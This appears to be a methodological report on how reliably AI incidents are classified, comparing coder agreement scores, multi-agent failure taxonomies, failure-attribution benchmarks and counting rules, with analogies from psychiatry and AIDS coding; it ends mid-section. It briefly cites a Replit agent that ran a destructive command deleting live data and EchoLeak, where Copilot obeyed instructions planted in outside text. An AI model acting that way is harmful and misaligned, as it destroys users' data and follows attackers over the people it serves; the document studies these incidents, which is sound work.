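*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have, most of them from the OECD's incident monitor. The coders gave each incident one category for harm to an individual, one for harm to the wider population, and one primary failure mode, meaning the mechanism most directly involved. To measure agreement, two coders independently rated a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing them.

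In a study by Jiao and colleagues, agreement between coders (Krippendorff's α) was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. The coders also flagged a plausible worst case when the reports could not confirm that harm had fully occurred, and agreement on these flags (Cohen's κ) was 0.58. By Krippendorff's standard, the score for failure modes is barely high enough for tentative conclusions, so the researchers treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

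The difference between 0.73 and 0.67 is in the expected direction, but it is small. Judging by how common each category was in the full collection, the coders agreed on roughly 80% of harms and 73% of failure modes. With 150 incidents, each α has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so the difference could be due to chance. The worst-case flag also concerns effects, which means that the coders' best and worst scores both came from questions about effects. (A κ for a yes-or-no question and an α for a long list are only roughly comparable.)

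Agreement was lowest where coders had to distinguish a violation of contextual norms from noncompliance with regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Three of these four categories (contextual norms, noncompliance and malicious use) account for 853 of the 1,331 incidents, or 64%. Jiao and colleagues classify the Snapchat chatbot incident mainly as a violation of contextual norms, because the chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. If the same conduct also broke a rule on child safety, a coder could reasonably choose noncompliance. The distinction between improper and malicious use depends on intent, which was also hard to code consistently in hospital records, where codes for self-harm had the lowest average agreement of the external causes.

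The list of failure modes mixes different kinds of category. Hallucination is a process inside the model, malicious use is a person's conduct, and noncompliance is a product's legal position. All three can apply to one incident, but the coder has to choose one, so some of the disagreement about "causes" comes from overlapping categories and might disappear with a better list.

Coders also needed conventions for classifying harms. When a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues code this as a loss of autonomy because nobody was physically injured. They code a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot as loss of life, although a coder could also have called it psychological harm. Coders could leave the individual harm blank when reports gave too little detail, as they did in 112 incidents,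 but they gave every incident a failure mode. This may have raised the agreement score for harms slightly, since α ignores a case that only one coder has rated.

### Server outages and security incidents

Two other studies don't fit the expected pattern. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025 and sorted their root causes into infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine and operations. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, so these were failures of a service that agents might depend on, not of agents themselves.

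Two raters first labelled about a fifth of the incidents with a draft rulebook, reconciled their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. The researchers relabelled 31 incidents drawn at random from the engineers' work. Agreement between their labels and the engineers' was κ = 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. The inference engine accounted for about 60% of all incidents and infrastructure for about 20%. With that mix, a κ of 0.89 corresponds to two disagreements among the 31 incidents, and a third disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.83.

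These coders agreed on causes much more than the coders of the child-related incidents did. But Ranganathan and colleagues did not measure agreement on harm, so their study shows only that people can code causes reliably under some conditions.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, had more trouble with effects. They designed a form for reporting AI security incidents, and three of them used it to tag five incidents from existing databases. Because coders could write their own tags, the researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags two coders share divided by the number of different tags they used between them. If one coder uses tags A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. The researchers' index averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The index does not correct for chance, so this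 average is not equivalent to a κ of 0.71.

The three coders disagreed most in the fields on harm. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, which is also a question about implications. However, two of them had much less background in classifying harm than the third. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that coders need guidelines. Five incidents are enough to show that harm is not always the easiest field to code, but too few to establish that it is generally the hardest.

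### Why coders agreed so well on the outages

Ranganathan and colleagues had operational logs, dashboards and postmortem reports in which engineers had already described the root cause, so their coders mostly had to classify causes rather than find them. The hospital analysts studied by Smits and colleagues found root causes easier to classify than to identify.

Jiao and colleagues' coders relied largely on news, legal and regulatory reports, which often omit the mechanism of the failure. Paeth and colleagues mention accidents involving the same model of autonomous vehicle, where reports often lack the technical details to distinguish one accident from another. In such cases, two coders can agree on a cause only if they make the same guess.

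When an incident had several contributing factors, the outage coders also had a rule to choose the one mentioned first in the incident summary. WHO has a similar tie-break for death certificates with two causal chains. Such a rule makes coders more consistent, but the label then depends on how whoever wrote the summary happened to order the facts. If an engineer mentions a timeout before the faulty server that caused it, the outage counts as an engine failure.

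Having only four categories probably helped less than the logs did. Fewer categories give coders fewer ways to disagree, but they also raise the agreement expected by chance, which κ corrects for. In the child-related study, the worst-case flag had only two values but the lowest score, while MAST, a taxonomy with 14 categories, reached a κ of 0.88. Whether two categories can describe the same fact seems to matter more than how many categories there are. The outage categories correspond fairly closely to different parts of a computer system, whereas one decision by a company can violate both a social norm and a regulation.

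The effect of reconciling disagreements beforehand is harder to assess because all three teams had some practice. Jiao and colleagues tried out their codebook on a first batch of incidents, and two of Bieringer's team coded 16 incidents and then rewrote some of the questions. Only the outage study clearly describes coders settling their disagreements and turning the results into rules before the test. Its coders also had the logs and the short list, so we can't tell from their score how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by having the same coders classify the same incidents with and without the postmortems.

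Coders can also agree closely when a scheme mixes causes with effects. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a κ of 1.00 between its author and an engineer at Meta, who separately classified 20 incidents under a six-class scheme. The engineer marked four incidents as ambiguous, although both coders chose the same class for each. In two of the four, a model had invented legal advice or citations, so the incident fit the hallucination class by its mechanism and the legal liability class by its consequence.

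*Evaluation Blindness* treats the two coders' agreement on all 20 incidents as strong evidence that the classes are unambiguous, but it may only show that two specialists share a habit in how they classify incidents. A lawyer who cared more about liability might have chosen different classes. The sample is also so small that two coders with a true agreement rate of 86% would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on every incident.

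### MAST and the traces of multi-agent systems

Some AI systems divide a task between several agents. Researchers can study these systems' failures using traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did. The best-known classification of these failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 2025. Its developers counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve the task's intended objectives. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

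Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces to check the categories, and their agreement (κ) was 0.88. This is high for 14 categories, but 15 traces may have contained only one or two examples of some categories. The score also comes from the project that drew up the taxonomy.

Traces make the coders' work easier because many MAST modes are visible in them. A reader can see an agent repeat a step or ignore another agent's message without knowing what in the model produced that behaviour. Such modes are partly events and partly mechanisms. Every case has the same basic effect, an uncompleted task, so the κ of 0.88 doesn't measure how well people code consequences. Annotators find it harder to pick the decisive step in a trace, and experts in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) often disagreed about which step was decisive.

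MAST's developers also built a language model annotator. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of when agents should consult stronger models, reports that the annotator matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a κ of 0.77. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 74%. That would make sense if the annotator gave a yes-or-no answer for each failure mode and most answers were no. Much of the 94% would then come from modes that were plainly absent.

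*Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST to failed runs and found 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label. Although lower than 94%, this may be the stronger result, because two coders choosing one label from 14 would seldom match by chance. If chance agreement were 20%, for example, κ would be about 0.84. The paper also cautions that several modes require agents to communicate, so a system whose agents never exchange messages can't show them. Differences between two systems' failure profiles may therefore reflect their design more than their reliability.

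Other teams have found failures that MAST does not cover well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared MAST's failure modes with three failures by groups of agents that were estimating probabilities. In the first, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, which fitted MAST's group for misalignment between agents. In the second, later stages did not check the evidence from earlier ones, which fitted the verification group. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint, which did not fit cleanly into any single mode.

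*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) is about agents that work for different parties and keep their information private, whereas MAST's developers studied agents with a shared workspace. Some failures in its taxonomy have no MAST equivalent, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent has its own context. The good agreement on MAST may not hold for such systems, because annotators would have to force some failures into the nearest category.

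### Language models as coders

Public databases are too large for most teams to code by hand, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the tool behind MIT's incident tracker.

MIT says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. It also acknowledges that the tool still makes some misclassifications. The comparison is hard to interpret without a number, because two experts may not agree very well. The tool may also have an advantage, because a consensus usually contains fewer individual mistakes than one expert's labels, so it is easier to match.

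MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test on ten incidents, one from each of MIT's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. The pilot was meant to identify taxonomies the model has particular difficulty applying and to prepare for a larger study. Ten incidents might reveal a serious problem with a taxonomy, but they are too few to give a reliable error rate for each of its categories.

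*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, including Mylius, 2026) reports scores for a different tool. A user specifies the people or systems at risk (the subject) and the harm to count (the risk event), and the tool's model decides whether each incident matches both. The researchers tested it with three human raters on injury or damage involving autonomous vehicles, and with four raters on chatbot conversations about self-harm.

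| Topic and decision | Average κ between humans | Average κ between model and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles: risk event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles: both match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: risk event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: both match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On the combined decision, the model agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. But for vehicles, it was much worse than people at recognising the risk event, which the combined score does not show. The people agreed well on risk events for both topics, which somewhat supports the idea that effects are easy to code. However, they only had to decide whether one specified harm had occurred, while Jiao and colleagues' coders had to choose among eleven categories.

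Mengesha and colleagues tested only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a single run, and they call the test a sanity check. One rater's answers on chatbots matched the model's perfectly, and the researchers suspect that the model's labels had leaked to the rater. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model from 2024, so current models might do considerably better.

Other comparisons with people have been less favourable. Bieringer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's agreement with their human coders was only about 0.55, and they recommend using language models to support human coders rather than replace them. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified which of 171 work tasks were involved in each of 286 incidents. Its κ with the consensus of two researchers was 0.76, below the study's reference level. The researchers first marked whether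 they agreed with the model's answers, which could have inflated the score because people who see an answer first may be inclined to accept it.

### Consistent labels can still be wrong

Asking a model the same question several times is a common way to check its labels. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a model to classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This works well against random mistakes. If a model wrongly assigns a category 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent across runs, the wrong category will appear in at least two of three runs only 2.8% of the time.

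Taking a vote across three runs does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that read only early news stories about the Replit deletion could wrongly call the data loss permanent in all three runs, and the vote would not remove the error. A model could also get the mechanism wrong every time if it relied on the Replit agent's own statement that it had panicked.

Stable totals are even weaker evidence. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) used a model to label the actions people took in response to AI incidents, and found that different prompts produced almost the same distribution of labels. But the model could assign a label to 100 incidents under each prompt without choosing the same 100. Ruling this out requires comparing the labels incident by incident. Even then, both sets of labels might contain the same errors, because the same model produced them.

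Using different models reduces this risk but does not remove it. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three models independently assigned each of 6,639 incidents to one of 20 security categories or marked it "out of scope". The study treats agreement among all three as a sign of confidence and disagreement as a sign of ambiguity, which helps in deciding which incidents people should check first. But the models were trained on much of the same text, so they may all misread an incident in the same way. Harm was again no easier to code. The study reports less confidence in its counts for 342 harm incidents, which read like news stories, than in those for security incidents.

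Models can also disagree when they receive identical material. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three models used the same definitions to judge failures in multi-agent systems from the final response and the correct answer, but sometimes gave different detailed reasons for the same failure. A judge that saw only the response could also mistake a run that never finished properly for a success, while live monitoring correctly counted it as a failure. More runs or more judges would not fix this, because the response alone doesn't show whether the run finished properly.

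A better test compares the model with people who have more information, such as the engineers who investigated the incident. If the human coders have only the news report that the model was given, they and the model may agree perfectly and still be wrong about the cause.

### The scores side by side

The scores below come from different incidents and different measures, so small differences between rows mean little.

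| Study | Axis | Number of categories | Source material | Stage of measurement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Consequence | 11 for individuals, 11 for the population | Public reports | 150 incidents, before consensus | α 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Mostly mechanism, mixed with misuse and regulation | Several, in four families | Public reports | 150 incidents, before consensus | α 0.67 |
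| Jiao and colleagues | Possible consequence | 2 | Public reports | 150 incidents, before consensus | κ 0.58 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Mechanism | 4 | Internal logs and postmortems | 31 incidents, after a reconciled pilot | κ 0.89 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Several, including consequence | Open tags | Incident databases | 5 incidents, after a first coding round | Jaccard 0.71 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Mixed | 6 | Written accounts of incidents | 20 incidents, author against outside engineer | κ 1.00 |
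| MAST, human annotators | Mechanism and event | 14 | Agent traces | 15 traces, during development | κ 0.88 |
| MAST, language model | Mechanism and event | 14 | Agent traces | Model against experts | κ 0.77 |
| *Ask Your Advisor* | Mechanism and event | 14 | Traces of failed runs | Later use by another team | 87.5% raw agreement |
| Mengesha and colleagues, vehicles | Consequence | 3 (yes, no, indeterminate) | Incident databases | Between humans; model against humans | κ 0.80; κ 0.51 |
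| Mengesha and colleagues, chatbots | Event | 3 (yes, no, indeterminate) | Incident databases | Between humans; model against humans | κ 0.87; κ 0.83 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | None of the four (work task) | 171 | News reports | Model against human consensus | κ 0.76 |

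## What can be coded when the mechanism is unknown?

Public incident reports usually describe what an agent did but seldom explain why. The engineers who coded Microsoft's outages had logs and postmortems, but a coder at a public database normally has news stories and perhaps a statement from the company. These sources are often enough to record the event and the consequence, but the coder has to guess the mechanism, leave the field blank or fall back on a label such as "hallucination" or "rogue agent".

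A failure label that doesn't specify a mechanism works much like the name of a syndrome, which is a set of signs and symptoms that tend to occur together, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Coders generally apply the label "hallucination" because an output was false, although the word sounds like a process inside a model. Suppose a customer-service agent describes a refund policy that the company doesn't have. The model may have made the policy up, a search tool may have failed without warning, or the agent may have read a document the company had withdrawn. The customer gets the same false answer in each case, but each cause needs a different repair.

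Psychiatry still relies on syndromes for most of its diagnoses, while specialists in infectious disease have replaced many of theirs with named causes.

### Psychiatry after 1980

In the 1970s, the US–UK Diagnostic Project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who more often diagnosed mood disorders such as depression. The American Psychiatric Association responded in 1980 with DSM-III, the third edition of its diagnostic manual. Psychiatrists disagreed about what caused most disorders, so DSM-III largely left causes out and defined disorders by their symptoms. A diagnosis of major depression, for example, required low mood or loss of interest, plus at least four of eight listed symptoms for at least two weeks.

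Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, compare the agreement between clinicians (Cohen's κ) before DSM-III, in its field trials, and in the field trials for DSM-5, the edition of 2013:

| Diagnosis | Review by Spitzer and Fleiss, 1970s | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Affective disorders | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.28 for depression |
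| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder |

The DSM-5 figures for agreement between clinicians are close to or below those from before 1980, although the DSM-III trials had seemed to show that explicit criteria solved the problem. Part of the drop since DSM-III arises because those trials put all affective disorders in one group, so two clinicians who chose depression and mania for the same patient would have counted as agreeing. The DSM-5 researchers also used a lower standard, calling a κ of 0.40 to 0.59 "good", whereas Spitzer and Fleiss called only values above 0.7 satisfactory. Even on the DSM-5 scale, as *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* notes, the 0.28 for major depression was only "questionable".

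Boberg and colleagues also ran a new test, in which 1,038 doctors in 19 countries chose ICD-10 diagnoses for written cases. Everyone given a case read the same facts, and the researchers merged closely related diagnoses before comparing answers. Agreement (Krippendorff's α) was still only 0.48, meaning two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Psychiatrists did not do significantly better than trainees. The doctors matched the reference diagnosis in 94% of answers on the bipolar case but in only 37% to 54% on the three schizophrenia cases. So defining a category by its appearance doesn't guarantee that people will recognise it, and some appearances are much easier to recognise than others.

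Even when clinicians agree on a diagnosis, the patients who receive it may have different underlying conditions. The US National Institute of Mental Health began its Research Domain Criteria project in 2009 on the premise that groups based on symptoms may not correspond to underlying mechanisms. Thomas Insel, then the institute's director, argued in 2013 that the rest of medicine would not classify diseases by the type of chest pain. The DSM-III criteria for depression, for example, required four of eight symptoms, so two patients could both qualify without sharing any of the eight. A researcher looking for the cause of "depression" could therefore be studying several conditions at once, even if clinicians agreed perfectly on who had it.

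The label "rogue agent" has the same weakness. If every coder applied it to any agent that acted outside its instructions, κ would be high, but the category could include both a model that pursued its own goal and one that lost track of its instructions because of a software bug. Those two failures might not have a common fix.

### How AIDS became HIV disease

In June 1981 the CDC described five young men in Los Angeles with pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that seldom affects people with healthy immune systems. In September 1982 it defined acquired immune deficiency syndrome (AIDS) by what doctors could observe, as a disease that pointed to weakened cellular immunity in someone with no known reason for it. The definition was provisional from the start because it depended on the cause being unknown.

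The definition still allowed investigators to count cases and see that the disease spread through sex and blood, and by March 1983 US health agencies had issued advice on prevention. That year, researchers in Paris isolated the virus later called HIV. Other work soon established it as the cause, and a blood test followed in 1985. The CDC then revised its definition to use the test, which excluded most patients who tested negative. Some people had a similar immune deficiency without HIV, and in 1992 the CDC gave their condition a separate name.

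American death statistics had no code for HIV until 1987, so coders filed HIV deaths under immune deficiency, pneumocystosis, various cancers and other conditions. ICD-10 later put HIV disease in its chapter on infections. A plot of deaths by cause across 1987 therefore shows a jump that comes partly from the recoding.

A name based on appearance can be useful before anyone knows the mechanism, provided that somebody replaces it once the mechanism is known. Whether this will work for agent failures depends on how often investigators can find the mechanism. They have some advantages over doctors, since they can read an agent's code, record its steps and run it again.

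### Faults that developers had already repaired

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) coded 385 faults from 40 public software repositories for agents. They coded each fault separately by type (what was wrong in the software), symptom (what a developer saw) and root cause (why the fault arose). For example, one framework crashed (the symptom) because a function had returned nothing where the next component expected a pair of values.

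The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a data schema mismatch, in which one component produces data in a form that another cannot use. For example, a model may write loosely structured text for a program that requires exact fields. Dependency drift, in which outside software changes and breaks the agent, came second at 21.9%, followed by the complexity of keeping track of an agent's state (14.1%) and unstable interfaces to models (11.6%). Most of these are ordinary engineering problems, and none would be obvious from a label such as "rogue agent".

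Because symptoms and causes have separate codes, Shah and colleagues could measure how well one predicts the other. They use a figure called confidence, which is the share of faults with a given symptom that also have a given root cause:

| Symptom | Most closely associated root cause | Faults with both | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency installation errors | Dependency drift | 26 | 0.93 |
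| Build errors | Dependency drift | 18 | 0.56 |
| Agent behaviour anomalies | State management complexity | 12 | 0.50 |
| LLM interaction errors | Model interface instability | 10 | 0.45 |
| Unhandled exceptions | Error propagation failures | 19 | 0.42 |

A coder who sees an installation error can infer the cause fairly safely. Behaviour anomalies, such as repeated steps or violations of the agent's assigned role, are closest to what public incident reports describe. For these, the best guess is state management, which is the cause half the time. That guess is still informative, because state management accounts for only 14% of causes overall. But the 50% figure is based on 24 faults, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

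Inference from public reports is probably harder than this. Shah and colleagues used closed issues and merged code changes, so a developer had usually already found and fixed the fault. They also excluded problems that nobody could reproduce. Most of the sample came from frameworks for building agents, and few of the faults resemble the Replit deletion. One developer in their survey of 145 practitioners noted that many failures produce no error, only an output that "looks correct but is logically wrong".

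The reliability of the labels is also uncertain. The paper's κ, which rose from 0.32 to 0.83 after discussion, measures agreement on which repositories to include, not on how to label the faults. Two of the researchers labeled the faults in batches of 25 and settled disagreements as they went.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Another line of research looks for the point in a failed run where things went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A method has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. To define that step, let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the rest of the run adjust:

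Step t is decisive if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest is the answer. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best scores among the automated methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

Scores have since risen considerably. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models to find the step. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) selected the steps that contributed to the final answer, then gave a model an organised record of them. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failures from much longer runs and tested their own method. The table shows each study's best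 score for identifying the exact step, along with the same method's score for identifying the agent.

| Failed runs | Average length in steps | Correct agent | Correct step | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | About 9 | 68.3% | 54.8% | Luo and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 29 to 52, depending on the count | 78.6% | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
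| LongRCA | 156 | 51.1% | 24.1% | *LongRCA Bench* |

These studies ran their tests under different conditions. On Who&When, Luo and colleagues told the model the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator may not have. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) withheld the answer and reached 50.0% on the automatically assembled teams and 32.8% on the hand-built system. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they tested only 28 hand-built runs, so one run changes the score by almost four points.

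*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, identifying the right step in 91.4% of runs on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. But its method was trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and it reached only 45.4% and 33.3% on the original Who&When with separate training data. The newer benchmark also seems easier, because a model not trained for the task scored about 64% on it and at most 32% on the original.

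Mistakes are harder to find in long runs because the visible failure may come much later. In the LongRCA runs, the root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measured the delay by restarting coding agents from different points in 47 failed runs to see where the chance of success fell. The median position of the decisive step was 28% of the way through the run. In one run of 41 steps, the decisive step was step 13, and the first explicit sign of failure appeared at step 19. Seven of the 47 runs showed no explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit.

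Better records make failures easier to diagnose. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably identify the cause from the logs, which record the agents' outputs but not their inputs. In the paper's own collection of 220 failures, adding the inputs and the system's configuration raised accuracy in identifying the step where the failure arose from 17% to 30%. Also allowing the system to be re-run raised it to 33%. Press reports of incidents contain much less information than even the logs without inputs.

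Part of the remaining difficulty is that people disagree about the right answer. Before discussion, Chen and colleagues' experts reached an α of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the responsible step, the latter just below Krippendorff's minimum. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, three experts independently marked every step that they thought had helped cause a failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. The paper concludes that many failures have several defensible causes. This is plausible, but the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some steps may have only one mark because the other experts overlooked them or had a stricter standard for what counts as a mistake.

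Definitions of the cause differ as well. Suppose one agent misreads a date at step 4, and a second agent, whose job is to check dates, approves it at step 9. Correcting either step would save the run. Under the Who&When rule, the cause is step 4 because it is earlier. Chen and colleagues would choose step 9 because the run was still recoverable until the checker failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step whose correction would have avoided the failure from the earliest deviation that led to it. Two databases could therefore record different causes for the same run, and both could be correct under their own definitions.

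Correctly identifying the step where an agent failed does not always reveal the mechanism. For the Replit deletion, we already know the step but not why the model took it, and a method that scored 100% on these benchmarks would not explain why.

### What to put in the mechanism field

A coder who doesn't know the mechanism can still record what came immediately before the failure. *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, a workshop proposal for the machine-learning conference ICML, asks researchers to find minimal triggers that reliably reproduce a failure. A trigger is useful even if nobody can explain it, because a developer can use it to test whether a repair works. Until someone has reproduced the failure, a phrase like "failed after empty query results" shows only a sequence, as "pneumonia after surgery" does under ICD-11's rule on causal wording.

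The mechanism itself needs a confidence level, as in GMF's distinction between "known" and "potential" causes. Levels based on evidence should be more consistent than levels based on how sure the coder feels. A workable scale might look like this:

| Level | Minimum evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Investigators reproduced the failure, or removed the suspected fault and saw the failure stop | EchoLeak: Copilot followed instructions in outside text |
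| Probable | A log, a full trace or an engineer's account shows the fault | Replit: development work had direct access to live data |
| Possible | The coder infers the fault from the event and from similar cases | A repeated action that looks like a state-management fault |
| Unknown | The evidence does not favour any mechanism | Replit: what led the model from empty results to a destructive command |

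Replit appears twice because a failure can have one well-supported contributing fault and another that nobody has explained. The agent's statement that it panicked belongs in the record as something it wrote afterwards, but it shouldn't raise the confidence level.

Agents behave differently from run to run, so one successful repeat is not enough for "confirmed". In the 41-step run above, the estimated chance of success from the start was 50%, so an investigator who changed something irrelevant and reran it once would have had an even chance of seeing the failure disappear. For runs that nobody can repeat, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly limits attribution to the first upstream fault that the trace can support, since the last visible error may only be where somebody noticed the problem.

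"Unknown" should have its own code, separate from a blank field, "none" and "other". A blank may mean nobody has looked. "None" means the coder looked and found there wasn't one, as with Replit's attack vector. "Other" means the coder knows the mechanism but the list has no category for it. ICD-11 makes a similar distinction between "other specified" and "unspecified" conditions. Without a code for "unknown", cases either disappear or end up in a misleading category. Shah and colleagues have no "unknown" among their twelve root causes, and the counts add up to only 361 of the 385 faults. The American rule that codes a shooting as an accident when the intent is not recorded is worse, because a reader of the data cannot tell which accidents are really cases of unknown intent.

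Finally, each uncertain entry needs a review date. If a company is still investigating an incident, the review could be a few months away, or sooner if the company publishes a postmortem or somebody reproduces the failure. Some mechanisms will remain unknown, and an editor could close the record after a second unsuccessful review. When an editor changes a code, the old one should stay in the record with the date of the change. Otherwise readers couldn't tell whether a rise in one mechanism, like the jump in HIV deaths in 1987, came partly from editors reclassifying old cases.

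## How do overlapping categories distort counts and priorities?

Some incidents fit two categories even when investigators have found the mechanism and recorded it carefully. A database that allows only one category per incident needs a rule for these cases, and the totals can depend heavily on that rule.

### One hundred incidents under three rules

Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, and its categories include "prompt injection" and "data leak". In 40 incidents, a prompt injection leaked data, as EchoLeak could have done. Another 20 were injections with some other result, such as an unwanted purchase. In 15, data leaked without an injection, for example because an agent emailed a file to the wrong person. The remaining 25 involved neither.

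Coders file the 40 mixed incidents as injections under a cause-first rule and as leaks under an effect-first rule. A third option is to allow both labels.

| Rule | Injection | Leak | Neither | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 |
| Effect first | 20 | 55 | 25 | 100 |
| Both labels allowed | 60 | 55 | 25 | 140 |

Although no incident is misread in any of the three rows, injections outnumber leaks four to one under the first rule, while leaks outnumber injections almost three to one under the second. A company that split a security budget between the two problems in proportion to these counts would spend 80% of it on injections under the first rule and 27% under the second.

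If the database has no rule for mixed incidents, each coder decides, and the ranking depends on how many of the 40 they call injections. Injections come out ahead if that share is above about 44%. With an even split, injections lead by 40 to 35, and moving three mixed incidents out of that category would reverse the order.

Counts from a single list can also mislead people about how many incidents a fix would prevent. Blocking every injection would prevent 60 incidents, but someone reading the counts under the effect-first rule would expect it to prevent only 20.

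Allowing both labels gives the right count for each category, but the counts no longer add up to the number of incidents. Adding 60 and 55 gives a total of 115 incidents involving an injection or a leak, when only 75 did. Percentages are ambiguous too, since injections make up 60% of the incidents but 43% of the labels. MIT warns of the same problem in its incident tracker, where harm counts overlap. Readers can see how many incidents involved financial loss, but they can't add the count for psychological harm to get the number that involved either.

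Real incidents can have many more labels than the ones in this example. *genai-incidents*, a public dataset, allows several OWASP categories per record. IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack* (2026), the announcement of a talk for engineers, mentions a case study in which one poisoned document involves six of the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 list for language models. In a chart that counts labels, that one case could count as much as six incidents with one label each.

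### When a new rule looks like a trend

Suppose the database uses the cause-first rule one year and the effect-first rule the next, and the same mix of 100 incidents occurs in both years. Recorded injections fall from 60 to 20 and recorded leaks rise from 15 to 55. Readers of the annual report might credit better filters for the fall and call for urgent work on leaks, although only the rule has changed.

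Real growth can disappear in the same way. If incidents double to 200 in the second year with the same mix, 120 of them are injections. The effect-first rule records only 40 of those as injections, so the chart shows injections falling by a third when they actually doubled.

A sudden jump in a count, like the one in American HIV deaths in 1987, may prompt somebody to check the coding manual. Gradual drift is harder to notice. If coders move four more of the mixed incidents from "injection" to "leak" each year, recorded injections fall from 60 to 56 to 52 to 48, which looks like steady progress.

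If one overlapping category grows and the other shrinks but their total stays the same, the coding rule may have changed. In the example, injections and leaks add up to 75 under either single-label rule. Attackers could also have switched from one method to another, so a better check is to classify one year's incidents under both rules. Here, the new rule gives 0.33 times as many injections as the old one and 3.67 times as many leaks. An analyst could use these ratios to adjust the earlier years' counts, as long as the mix of incidents had not changed much.

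These incidents are invented, so they show that changing the rule can reverse a ranking, but not that this has happened in any particular database. The size of the effect depends on how many incidents fall into the overlap. With 4 mixed incidents instead of 40, changing the rule would change each count by only 4.

### Rare and serious categories

A few wrong labels hardly affect a large category but can swamp a small one. Suppose 2% of incidents truly belong to a rare category. Coders recognise 80% of those, and they wrongly put 3% of all other incidents in the same category. For 1,000 incidents, the expected numbers are:

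| | Truly in the category | Not in the category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders apply the label | 16 | 29.4 | 45.4 |
| Coders don't apply it | 4 | 950.6 | 954.6 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The general formula is:

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-label rate

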